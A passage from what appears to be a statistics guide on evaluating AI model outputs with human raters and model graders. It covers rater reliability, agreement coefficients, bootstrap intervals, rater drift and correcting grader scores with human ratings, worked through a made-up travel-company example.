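| 6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that people who publish datasets of averaged ratings should report the reliability of the averages as well as that of single ratings. Their example is a well-known set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. The reliability was 0.59 for one rating and 0.95 for the average of 13. To check such estimates, they collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the averages. The Spearman–Brown formula predicted the whole rise in reliability well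 from only two ratings per pair.

The reliability of an average rating should be reported with the number of raters. For news summaries, Narayanan found a reliability of 0.83 for the average of five crowdworkers and 0.79 for the average of three experts. Solving the formula for a single rating gives about 0.49 for a crowdworker and 0.56 for an expert, so the crowdworkers' average had the higher reliability only because it included more people.

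The reliability of the average is the right figure when someone will use each response's average rating, for example to pick the worst itineraries for repair or to check a model grader. The reliability of a single rating is better for judging the instructions and training, because an operator can raise the reliability of the average by paying for more ratings of the same poor quality. The single-rating figure is also the one to use if the next round will have only one rating per response. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both.

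The formula applies to means, and it assumes that additional raters will resemble the current ones and make unrelated mistakes. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes. They suggest comparing the votes of two separate panels, or simulating such panels by resampling the ratings.

Versions can be compared without reliable scores for every response. With three ratings, the residual variance alone gives one itinerary's average a standard error of √(24 / 3), or 2.8 points, so an itinerary that scores 10 could easily have a true score of 5 or 15. The average over 300 itineraries, each rated once by one of ten raters, had a standard error of only 0.48.

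### Agreement depends on the unit

Raters can disagree about every detail of a response and still give it the same penalty. Suppose a reply contains the sentence "You will receive a full refund". One rater highlights "a full refund" as a critical error, and another highlights the whole sentence. Their agreement depends on what the company compares:

| Unit | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
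| Exact highlight | 3 words | 6 words | None |
| Highlighted words | 3 words | The same 3 and 3 more | 0.67 |
| Severity | Critical | Critical | Full |
| Penalty | 25 | 25 | Full |

The 0.67 is an F1 score, calculated as twice the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the sum of the number each highlighted, or 2 × 3 / (3 + 6). James notes that researchers usually count exact matches of whole highlights, which would give 0 here. Percent agreement over all the words in a reply would be misleading, because both raters leave nearly every word unmarked.

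Raters can also agree on a penalty but disagree about the errors. If one rater finds a wrong form in a reply and the other finds five stiff phrases, both give it 5 penalty points. The company can use those ratings to calculate the average penalty, but its developers wouldn't know what to fix.

Raters usually agree less when they judge finer units. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.87 when two of them decided whether a review mentioned privacy or security, and 0.78 when they marked the relevant passages, though the two figures come from different samples of reviews. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) had AI models sort software problems into nested categories, and the models tended to agree less at the deeper levels.

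The ranking of systems is the coarsest unit, and agreement on it can be much higher than on single texts. Riley and colleagues measured how similarly two professional translators ranked the same translation systems, using Kendall's tau and averaging over pairs of translators:

| Basis of the ranking | English-to-German | English-to-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All documents that both translators rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

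Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two translators put about 65 per cent of the pairs of systems in the same order, and a tau of 0.85 means about 93 per cent. A missed error or a dislike of one phrase can change the order on a single document, but these accidents mostly cancel out over many documents, leaving lasting differences in how the two translators judge the systems.

The Chinese figure for all documents may be higher partly because each pair of Chinese raters had 90 or 91 documents in common, more than the German pairs had. An operator that saw only the 0.29 might have discarded ratings that ranked the systems consistently.

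The travel company has only two versions to rank, so it compares each rater's total penalties. These are the (invented) totals after the manager's corrections:

| Rater | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 100 | B |
| 2 | 140 | 118 | B |
| 3 | 73 | 82 | A |
| Mean | 110 | 100 | B |

All three totals for B include the same two critical errors, worth 50 points. Raters 1 and 2 marked so many stiff phrases and wrong instructions in A that B still scored better. Rater 3 did not mark most of these, so the critical errors decided the result. B's lead depends partly on how many minor faults a rater notices, and no agreement coefficient for single responses would have shown that.

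### Where the thresholds come from

Reports often compare a coefficient with a fixed threshold. The most common labels come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them as slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). It adds that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide.

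The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8 come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. He also wrote that the threshold should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. For the ICC, James reports that medical and psychological researchers often treat values above 0.75 as strong.

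Landis and Koch's labels for kappa don't suit other coefficients. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Under those labels, their agreement is moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using the labels for AC1. Agreement on the travel company's 100 replies would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

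The result also depends on which items the raters see. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, had 85 people choose which passages to black out in documents. Some passages, such as passwords, were always sensitive, and others were sensitive only in certain contexts. The researchers compared the decisions of pairs of people on each kind:

| Passages | Share of pairs that disagreed | Alpha |
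|---|---|---|
| Always sensitive | 18.3% | 0.069 |
| Sensitive in some contexts | 32.9% | 0.303 |
| Harmless | 10.2% | 0.148 |
| All together | Not given | 0.540 |

Alpha was lowest for the always-sensitive passages, although people disagreed about them much less than about the context-dependent ones. People blacked out nearly 90 per cent of the always-sensitive passages, so even two decisions picked at random would seldom have differed. Alpha for all the passages together was higher than for any one kind, because most people can tell a password from ordinary text. Similarly, the travel company could raise its alpha by adding obviously terrible replies to a set of good ones, without making its raters any better.

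Small samples make the labels even less meaningful. The interval for the company's kappa, −0.07 to 0.65, runs from below "slight" to "substantial". *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that researchers often gave agreement figures without interpreting them and tended to use samples too small for sound conclusions.

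James cites researchers who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and prefer to compare each result with a repetition of the same study. An operator can also start from the decision it must make. If the company will replace A based on the average penalty, it needs a small standard error for the difference, whatever alpha is. If it will discipline staff or withhold payment over the score of one reply, even an alpha of 0.8 is low, because a fifth of the variance in such scores would still be noise. For critical errors, it needs to know what share the raters catch, and no kappa threshold specifies that.

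### Finding the cause of low agreement

A low coefficient doesn't identify what went wrong. The company lists the disagreements that cost the most penalty points and sorts them by rater, error type and kind of prompt. It also looks at each rater's hidden repeats. The pattern usually suggests one of four causes:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Disagreements collect at one boundary, such as minor against major | Write a ruling with an example and rerate the affected replies |
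| Careless rater | One person disagrees with everyone on all kinds of replies, and with their own earlier ratings | Retrain or replace the rater and redo the ratings |
| Missing expertise | A rater is consistent but contradicts the manager on one subject | Teach the subject or give those prompts to someone who knows it |
| Difference of opinion | Raters are consistent, know the rules and still differ after discussion | Keep all the ratings, add raters and report the split |

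Disagreement caused by an unclear rule is the easiest to fix. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the largest disagreements were about how easily people could get and run a model, all between levels 2 and 3. The raters discussed the boundary and settled it before scoring the remaining models. On another attribute, both disagreements were about whether a model had a detailed introductory file or a full documentation website. Overlapping categories can also cause disagreement. Among the taxonomies that Nakashima and colleagues tested, those with less overlap between categories tended to produce higher agreement, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

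Repeat ratings reveal carelessness. A rater who often contradicts their own earlier grades for no reason will also disagree with everyone else. Low agreement with the others is not enough evidence of carelessness, since that rater may be the only one who knows the current rules. The company therefore compares the rater's grades with the manager's rulings before it replaces anyone. If the rater's work was good at first and became erratic, shorter sessions may be enough to fix the problem. Klie and colleagues list tiredness and distraction among the reasons ratings drift.

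Missing expertise is harder to notice, because raters who lack the same knowledge can agree with one another. If two agents have never handled a three-leg booking, their ratings of replies about such bookings may agree closely and still be wrong. Discussion won't help, because neither agent knows the answer. So the company looks for subjects on which the raters' grades differ from the manager's.

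Differences of opinion call for more caution because an operator can easily mistake them for errors. In the study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, people blacked out 47.7 per cent of the context-dependent passages. When the researchers looked at each person separately, they found that some had blacked out all of these passages and others hardly any. The overall figure alone could not distinguish this pattern from one in which everyone was unsure and chose almost at random. Because people were following different policies, clearer instructions could have produced agreement only by imposing one policy on everyone.

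The travel company does the same with tone. If each agent marks about a third of the refusals as rude, but never the same ones, the definition of rudeness is probably unclear. If one agent marks nearly all of them and the others almost none, the agents have different standards. The company can choose a house style and make it a rule, but if it wants to know how customers will react, it should keep both standards and ask more people.

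### High agreement on the wrong thing

An operator can raise agreement by simplifying the task. If the company told its raters to mark every reply containing the word "refund" as critical, they would agree almost perfectly. But they would wrongly mark version A's correct refusal of a refund as critical, and they would miss a promise to "return your money". James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can time pressure. For example, raters who hurry through 100 replies without flagging any will agree on all of them.

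No agreement coefficient can detect an error that all the raters share, because coefficients use only the ratings. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows this for yes-or-no labels. If the right answer is yes and every rater wrongly says no, the ratings are the same as if the right answer were no and every rater were correct. The paper also reports results from a Dawid–Skene model. When all four AI systems said that a filing contained no debt threshold, the model gave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that it did contain one, but it could not detect whether the four systems shared a blind spot.

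Evidence that the ratings are valid has to come from outside the table. The company's manager already reviews every reply with a critical flag, but errors that all three raters missed are in the replies that nobody flagged. So the manager also checks a random 50 of those against the current refund rules. If none of the 50 contains a false promise, up to about 6 per cent of the unflagged replies could still contain one. Even one false promise in the sample would mean that all three raters had missed it, and the company would check their instructions before trusting the agreement figures.

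## Comparing systems and repeating the benchmark

Version B averages 0.50 penalty points per conversation and version A averages 0.55. Before the travel company replaces A, it needs to know whether another 200 prompts or three other agents could easily have put A ahead.

### Paired differences

Both versions answered the same prompts, so the company can subtract one penalty from the other on each prompt:

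difference = A's penalty − B's penalty.

The 200 differences average 0.05, where a positive difference favours B. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √200. If each error falls on a different prompt, the standard deviation is 2.94 and the standard error is 0.21, about four times the average difference.

Pairing greatly reduces the standard error for the trip planner but not for the support assistant, whose two versions rarely fail on the same prompt. Treating the two sets of penalties as separate samples would give a standard error of 0.20. The company still uses the paired calculation, which is correct whether or not the versions fail on the same prompts.

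### The bootstrap

A standard error gives a good interval when the possible averages follow a bell curve. A few errors worth 25 points each make the curve lopsided, so the company uses the bootstrap, which estimates how much a score varies by resampling the data:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts come up several times, and about 37 per cent don't come up at all.
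2. Keep everything that belongs to a drawn prompt together, which here means both responses and all six ratings.
3. Calculate the average difference between A and B.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the 95 per cent interval.

For A and B, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the data are compatible with either version being much cheaper than the other.

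The company has to resample units that are independent of one another. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they consist of 100 cases with ten rewordings each, and a system that does badly on a case tends to do badly on its rewordings. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from the same case. A standard approximation shows how many independent items such a set is worth:

effective number = items / (1 + (items per case − 1) × correlation).

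Each case has 11 items, so the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 183 independent ones if items from the same case correlate at 0.5, and 116 if they correlate at 0.85. Resampling the items separately would have made the intervals two to three times too narrow. Wu and colleagues therefore resampled whole cases, each with all its rewordings, within each medical specialty so that every resample kept the same mix of specialties. To compare two systems, they used the same resampled cases for both.

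### Resampling the raters

Resampling only prompts shows how the result might change with other prompts but the same three raters. To allow for other raters, the company also draws three raters with replacement, including all of a rater's ratings each time that rater is drawn. B led by 17 points with rater 1 and by 22 with rater 2, but trailed by 9 with rater 3. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three raters, and A leads in four of them.

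With only three raters, the bootstrap understates the spread due to raters by about a fifth, and resampling can't show how a fourth rater would have scored the outputs. This hardly matters for the support assistant, because the uncertainty from prompts is about four times as large.

It matters more when raters' opinions affect the score on many items. In their May 2026 study, Pandita and colleagues compared three ways to resample a table of human ratings:

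| What they resampled | What happens to a strict rater |
|---|---|
| Items, and separately whole raters | The rater's strictness affects every drawn item |
| Items, then raters afresh within each item | The strictness averages out, because each item gets its own draw |
| Batches, then items and raters within each batch | The strictness affects every drawn item in the batch |

The middle method ignores who gave each rating. To test its effect, the researchers resampled real ratings to create an ideal model A, then made a worse model B by randomly changing 30 per cent of the answers. They calculated a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap between them at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

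| Data and measure | Ignoring rater identity | Tracking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, accuracy: p-value with 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| Chatbot safety, mean absolute error: p-value with 1,000 ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy: ratings needed for significance | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, mean absolute error: ratings needed for significance | 500 | 1,000 |

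The researchers tracked individual raters in the chatbot data, where all 123 people had rated every conversation, and batches in the toxicity data, where groups of people had each rated 20 comments. When the gap between the models was smaller, the result could depend on the method. With 20 per cent of the answers changed, the difference in accuracy on the chatbot data became significant with 25,000 ratings if the researchers ignored rater identity, but not even with 50,000 if they tracked it.

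These models are simulated from the raters' own answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real models. Ignoring which rater gave each rating should also matter less when the same people rate both systems, since much of their strictness cancels. But tracking raters takes no extra work once the table has a code for each one. An operator should resample the same way it assigned the work.

### Why two errors dominate the uncertainty

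B's two critical errors alone give its average penalty a standard error of about 0.18, more than three times its lead over A. The calculation is

√(25² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 200) = 0.18,

where 0.01 is the share of replies with a critical error. The weight enters as a square. The two errors contribute half of B's 100 penalty points but 88 per cent of the squared penalties from which its variance comes. Cost weighting therefore makes the uncertainty of the whole score depend mainly on a count of two.

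Separate error rates for each severity, with intervals, show how much the company knows about each. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, also works when the count is zero. The bootstrap doesn't, because A made no critical errors in the original sample, so no resample can contain one.

| Severity | A's rate | 95% interval | B's rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 30% | 24–37% | 10% | 7–15% |
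| Major | 5% | 2.7–9.0% | 3% | 1.4–6.4% |
| Critical | 0% | 0–1.9% | 1% | 0.3–3.6% |

B clearly makes fewer minor errors, but the evidence that it makes more critical errors is weak. An exact McNemar test uses only the prompts on which one version failed and the other didn't. There were two of these, and B failed on both. If the versions were equally prone to critical errors, there would be a one-in-two chance that the same version failed on both prompts. Even if A never failed alone, B would have to fail alone on at least six prompts for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

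*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) also reports serious risks separately from average scores. The researchers tested ten models on cases from a South African hospital, and AI graders gave the models' diagnoses low scores for patient safety in 10 to 18 per cent of cases. After the researchers adjusted the AI graders' scores to match those of more lenient doctors and set a new threshold, the rate was at most 2 per cent for every model. A published rate of serious errors therefore means little unless it comes with the definition of a serious error and a description of how strict the graders were.

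### More high-risk prompts and a rule set in advance

Without critical errors, B leads A by 0.30 points per conversation, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.51. Refund requests make up a tenth of the traffic, and a false promise deducts 25 points. B therefore stays ahead as long as its rate of false promises in refund requests is less than 0.30 / (0.1 × 25), or 12 percentage points, above A's. B made two false promises in 20 refund requests, so its rate could be anywhere between 3 and 30 per cent.

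So the decision depends mostly on one rate, which the company can measure cheaply. It collects 1,000 more refund requests and has both versions answer them. An agent checking only for promises needs perhaps 30 seconds per reply, so 2,000 replies take 17 hours and cost about $670. If B makes false promises in 6 per cent of its 1,000 replies, the interval is 4.7 to 7.6 per cent. Spending the same time on full ratings of ordinary conversations would barely narrow the interval.

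Oversampling refund requests among the 200 fully rated prompts would help much less. If 100 of the 200 were refund requests, the standard error of the difference would fall only from 0.20 to 0.16.

The company writes its decision rule before it collects the new replies:

B should replace A only if the whole 95 per cent interval for B's false-promise rate minus A's lies below 12 percentage points. Otherwise A should stay, and B should not be retested until someone has changed it.

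The rule puts the burden of proof on the new version and specifies what happens if the result is unclear. It also stops anyone from adding prompts until the preferred version wins. A more cautious company would set the limit below 12, because 12 depends on B's estimated lead on other errors.

Comparing more than two versions makes it more likely that a difference will look significant by chance. Five versions give ten pairs, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one false finding. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the correction raised the p-value for one of 24 comparisons from 0.022 to 0.54. Wu and colleagues applied the same correction and found no significant differences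 in severe harm among their four clinical tools.

### Rater drift

Six months later, the company wants to test version C. The prompts and rules are the same, but the agents may have become stricter or more lenient. *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of AI ratings of psychiatric interviews, describes this problem, called rater drift, as a gradual shift in a clinician's criteria through habit or fatigue. Its human raters met weekly to recalibrate.

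The best evidence that people's standards for AI answers change comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain all of the increase. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. An operator can therefore compare systems within a round more safely than penalties from different years.

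Raters' standards can also loosen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the score of an unchanged control idea rose by 0.44. Correcting for drift changed the new ideas' apparent gain to a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

The company can measure drift by mixing a random sample of A's stored responses with C's new ones, without telling the agents which are old. It then subtracts the change in the old responses from the apparent change between versions. Suppose the sample averages 0.55 points in the first round and 0.70 in the second, and C averages 0.60:

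| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent change | 0.60 − 0.55 | C is 0.05 worse |
| Drift | 0.70 − 0.55 | Raters are 0.15 harsher |
| Corrected change | 0.05 − 0.15 | C is 0.10 better |

Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, estimating how harsh voters were each month from votes on other unchanged models. The correction cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

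A small sample gives an uncertain estimate of drift, so when the company has to choose between A and C, it is safer to re-rate all 200 of A's responses, for about $600, and compare the versions using only the new ratings. The agents judge the old replies by the refund rules in force when they were written, and the company leaves out replies that mention an expired offer, which would show that they are old. Re-rating stored responses can only reveal a change in the raters. To find out whether A itself has changed, for example because its provider updated the model, the company has to collect new responses from A and have people rate them alongside the old ones.

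### When the panel changes

A new rater can hide a real improvement. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Staff had scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One rater scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first on the same batches. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the increase was 0.102 a month after the researchers adjusted for the raters.

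The second reviewer's strictness varied by criterion, so subtracting a single value wouldn't have corrected for it. That reviewer was much harsher than the first about slow replies, almost agreed about the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures (2.0 per cent against 5.0). Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between the reviewers from the agent's performance only because both reviewers had worked on nine of the batches. They advise having at least one rater work on every batch and giving part of each batch to two raters. If all the raters drift together, only having them rate old responses again will reveal it.

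Their data also show that a small batch gives little information about rare failures. The last batch contained 35 recordings and no critical failures, and the firm reported the rate as zero in its summary. By the Wilson method, that result is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent.

Bassett and colleagues tested whether a second panel would give the same scores as the first. In the first panel, pairs of specialists diagnosed 300 cases and scored one model's answer to each. The second panel re-scored 30 of those answers on the same 1-to-5 scales. Kappa between the panels was 0.41 for the diagnosis, 0.15 for the list of alternative diagnoses, 0.31 for the reasoning and 0.32 for safety. The second panel saw the first panel's diagnosis but not the patient's records, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a hospital that used a different panel each year couldn't safely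 attribute a change in scores to a change in the model.

The researchers also gave the 20 cases with the greatest disagreement between models and specialists to their most senior doctors. Judged against the senior doctors' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. This shows that a reference answer can need review, particularly when several good systems give a different answer. It doesn't show that models are generally better, because the cases were chosen for disagreement and the senior doctors saw both the models' and the specialists' answers.

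### New weights, scales and prompts

The company can recalculate every old score from the stored ratings if it changes only its scoring weights, but if it changes what counts as critical, people have to re-rate at least the old responses near the line between critical and non-critical.

An operator that changes its rating scale from 0–10 to 0–100 can't just multiply its old scores by ten to compare them with the new ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six AI models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. The models' scores agreed with people's most closely on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. On open-ended tasks such as summaries, the same model's scores didn't match well across scales, even after the researchers converted them to a common range.

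After replacing outdated prompts, the company can still compare versions on the prompts both have answered. If version A is still available, it answers the new prompts too.

Every round also gives developers information about the prompt set, even if they never see a prompt. They keep the changes that raised the score, and some of those changes raised it only by chance. Suppose ten variants of B are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.15. The highest-scoring variant will, on average, look about 0.23 points better than it is. The company can confirm the winner on prompts that it hasn't used before.

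### How long a result lasts

Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes stale. The interview agent's quality moved between the updates that its developers had logged, and after about five weeks the accumulated uncertainty was as large as the biggest change from any logged update. They call the figure imprecise, since a few sudden jumps produced most of the movement. Their formula is more useful to other operators than the five weeks:

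weeks until stale = (smallest important change² − variance just after the test) / variance added per week.

If the travel company cares about changes of 0.2 points, its result lasts until the variance reaches 0.2² = 0.04. With a variance of 0.01 after a round and an expected increase of 0.003 each week, that takes (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.003 = 10 weeks. The company can estimate the weekly increase only after several rounds.

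### When a model grader can extend human ratings

A model grader can rate thousands of responses for little money, which suits an operator that needs many prompts. It works best when people have already made the difficult judgements. In NOHARM, physicians had rated the harm of each action, so the grader only had to identify which listed actions a response recommended. One model extracted the actions and matched them to the list, and another reviewed the matches. On 1,410 labels, the grader's average kappa with three physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians. Replacing the reviewing model with one from another company gave 0.816.

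Such agreement doesn't validate the list or the instructions, as the rubric that concealed omissions in the study by Gringras showed.

Graders also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took AI-written notes of medical consultations, made copies with one error each, and measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the correct one. Guessing would give 0.50. Eight grader designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt or taking more votes didn't make detection of omissions usable.

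The grader detected omissions better when it listed the facts in the consultation and checked each one against the note. One version found 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the correct ones. Another found 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. The travel company already has a list of required facts for each prompt, so its grader should check those one at a time. Fox works at Composo, whose production grader was among those tested, though it did little better than guessing on omissions.

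The same study suggests that graders need written definitions of severity. Two models that graded the importance of facts without a rubric had a kappa of 0.177, while two models with a written rubric had a kappa of 0.662. The pairs of models and the facts also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase.

### Repeated runs of a grader

A model used as a grader may also rate the same material differently from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three open-weight models, running each three times on the same material. Alpha between a model's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 for checking summaries for false statements, and from 0.27 to 0.56 for choosing between conversations. Taking the majority of three runs brought the summary checks about one to two and a half percentage points closer to human labels. Turning off random sampling made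 the output repeatable but slightly less accurate.

Newer graders can be more consistent. The designs that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93.2 per cent of the time. An operator can measure its own grader's consistency by running it three times on 100 responses. Repeated runs average out random variation, but they can't correct an error that the grader makes every time.

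As Zhang and Esposito put it, a new version of a grader is a new rater, so the operator should run it on old responses before comparing scores. But if the operator keeps the old version, its scores can stop matching human judgments. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) compared human reviews of research papers with those of a model whose prompt never changed. The model still rewarded complex vocabulary in 2025, after human reviewers had stopped doing so. The company therefore collects some new human ratings in every round, even if its grader hasn't changed.

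### Correcting a grader with human ratings

Those human ratings can also correct the grader's average. The method, prediction-powered inference, measures the grader's error on a subset that people have rated and removes it from the overall result:

corrected mean = grader's mean on all responses + (people's mean on the subset − grader's mean on the subset).

Suppose the grader gives version C an average penalty of 0.40 on all responses. On the subset that people also rated, their average is 0.55 and the grader's is 0.42. The grader's average is 0.13 too low on the subset, so the corrected estimate for all responses is 0.40 + 0.13 = 0.53.

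*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes-or-no labels that this estimate has no systematic error. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, each further response that the grader rates reduces the variance without adding new bias. The standard error is roughly

√(variance of grader's ratings / all responses + variance of the gap / human-rated responses),

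where the gap is the difference between the people's and the grader's penalty for one response. Suppose the grader rates 2,000 responses and people rate 200 of them. The standard deviation is 2.6 for the people's penalties and 2.2 for the grader's:

| Method | Standard deviation of the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Not used | 0.18 |
| Corrected grader that finds most critical errors | 1.0 | 0.09 |
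| Corrected grader that misses most critical errors | 2.5 | 0.18 |

An automated grader that matches human ratings on stiff wording but misses false promises adds almost nothing, because each false promise it misses creates a 25-point gap. The company should check how well the grader matches human ratings on critical errors before it pays for thousands of automated ratings.

The correction rests on several assumptions:

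- **People rate a random subset.** *Metric Match* (2026) notes that this is the usual practice. If the company had people rate only replies that the grader had flagged, the gap would say nothing about errors in the others.
- **The human ratings are the right target.** If the agents use last year's refund rules, the correction makes the grader's average wrong in the same way.
- **The grader treats the subset like the rest.** Its version, prompt and scale have to be the same for both.
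- **The gap belongs to the system being scored.** A grader may favour one version's style, so the company needs a human-rated subset for each version. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) calculated a separate correction for every combination of task, model and setup.
- **The subset is large enough.** The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-rated items, because with very few, the correction can do worse than the human ratings alone. For errors that occur once in 100 replies, 15 is far too few.

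The same paper shows that, without the correction, significance tests on grader scores found differences where none existed. It also describes a refinement that gives the grader's scores less weight when they are less useful.

For yes-or-no labels, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the grader's error rates instead:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

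Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. If the grader flags 8 per cent of all refund replies, and it flags 80 per cent of false promises and passes 97 per cent of good replies, the corrected rate of false promises is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 6.5 per cent. If it flags only 2 per cent of all replies, the formula gives −1.3 per cent, which is impossible. False alarms alone would be expected to produce a 3 per cent flag rate if every reply were good, so someone has to read the replies.
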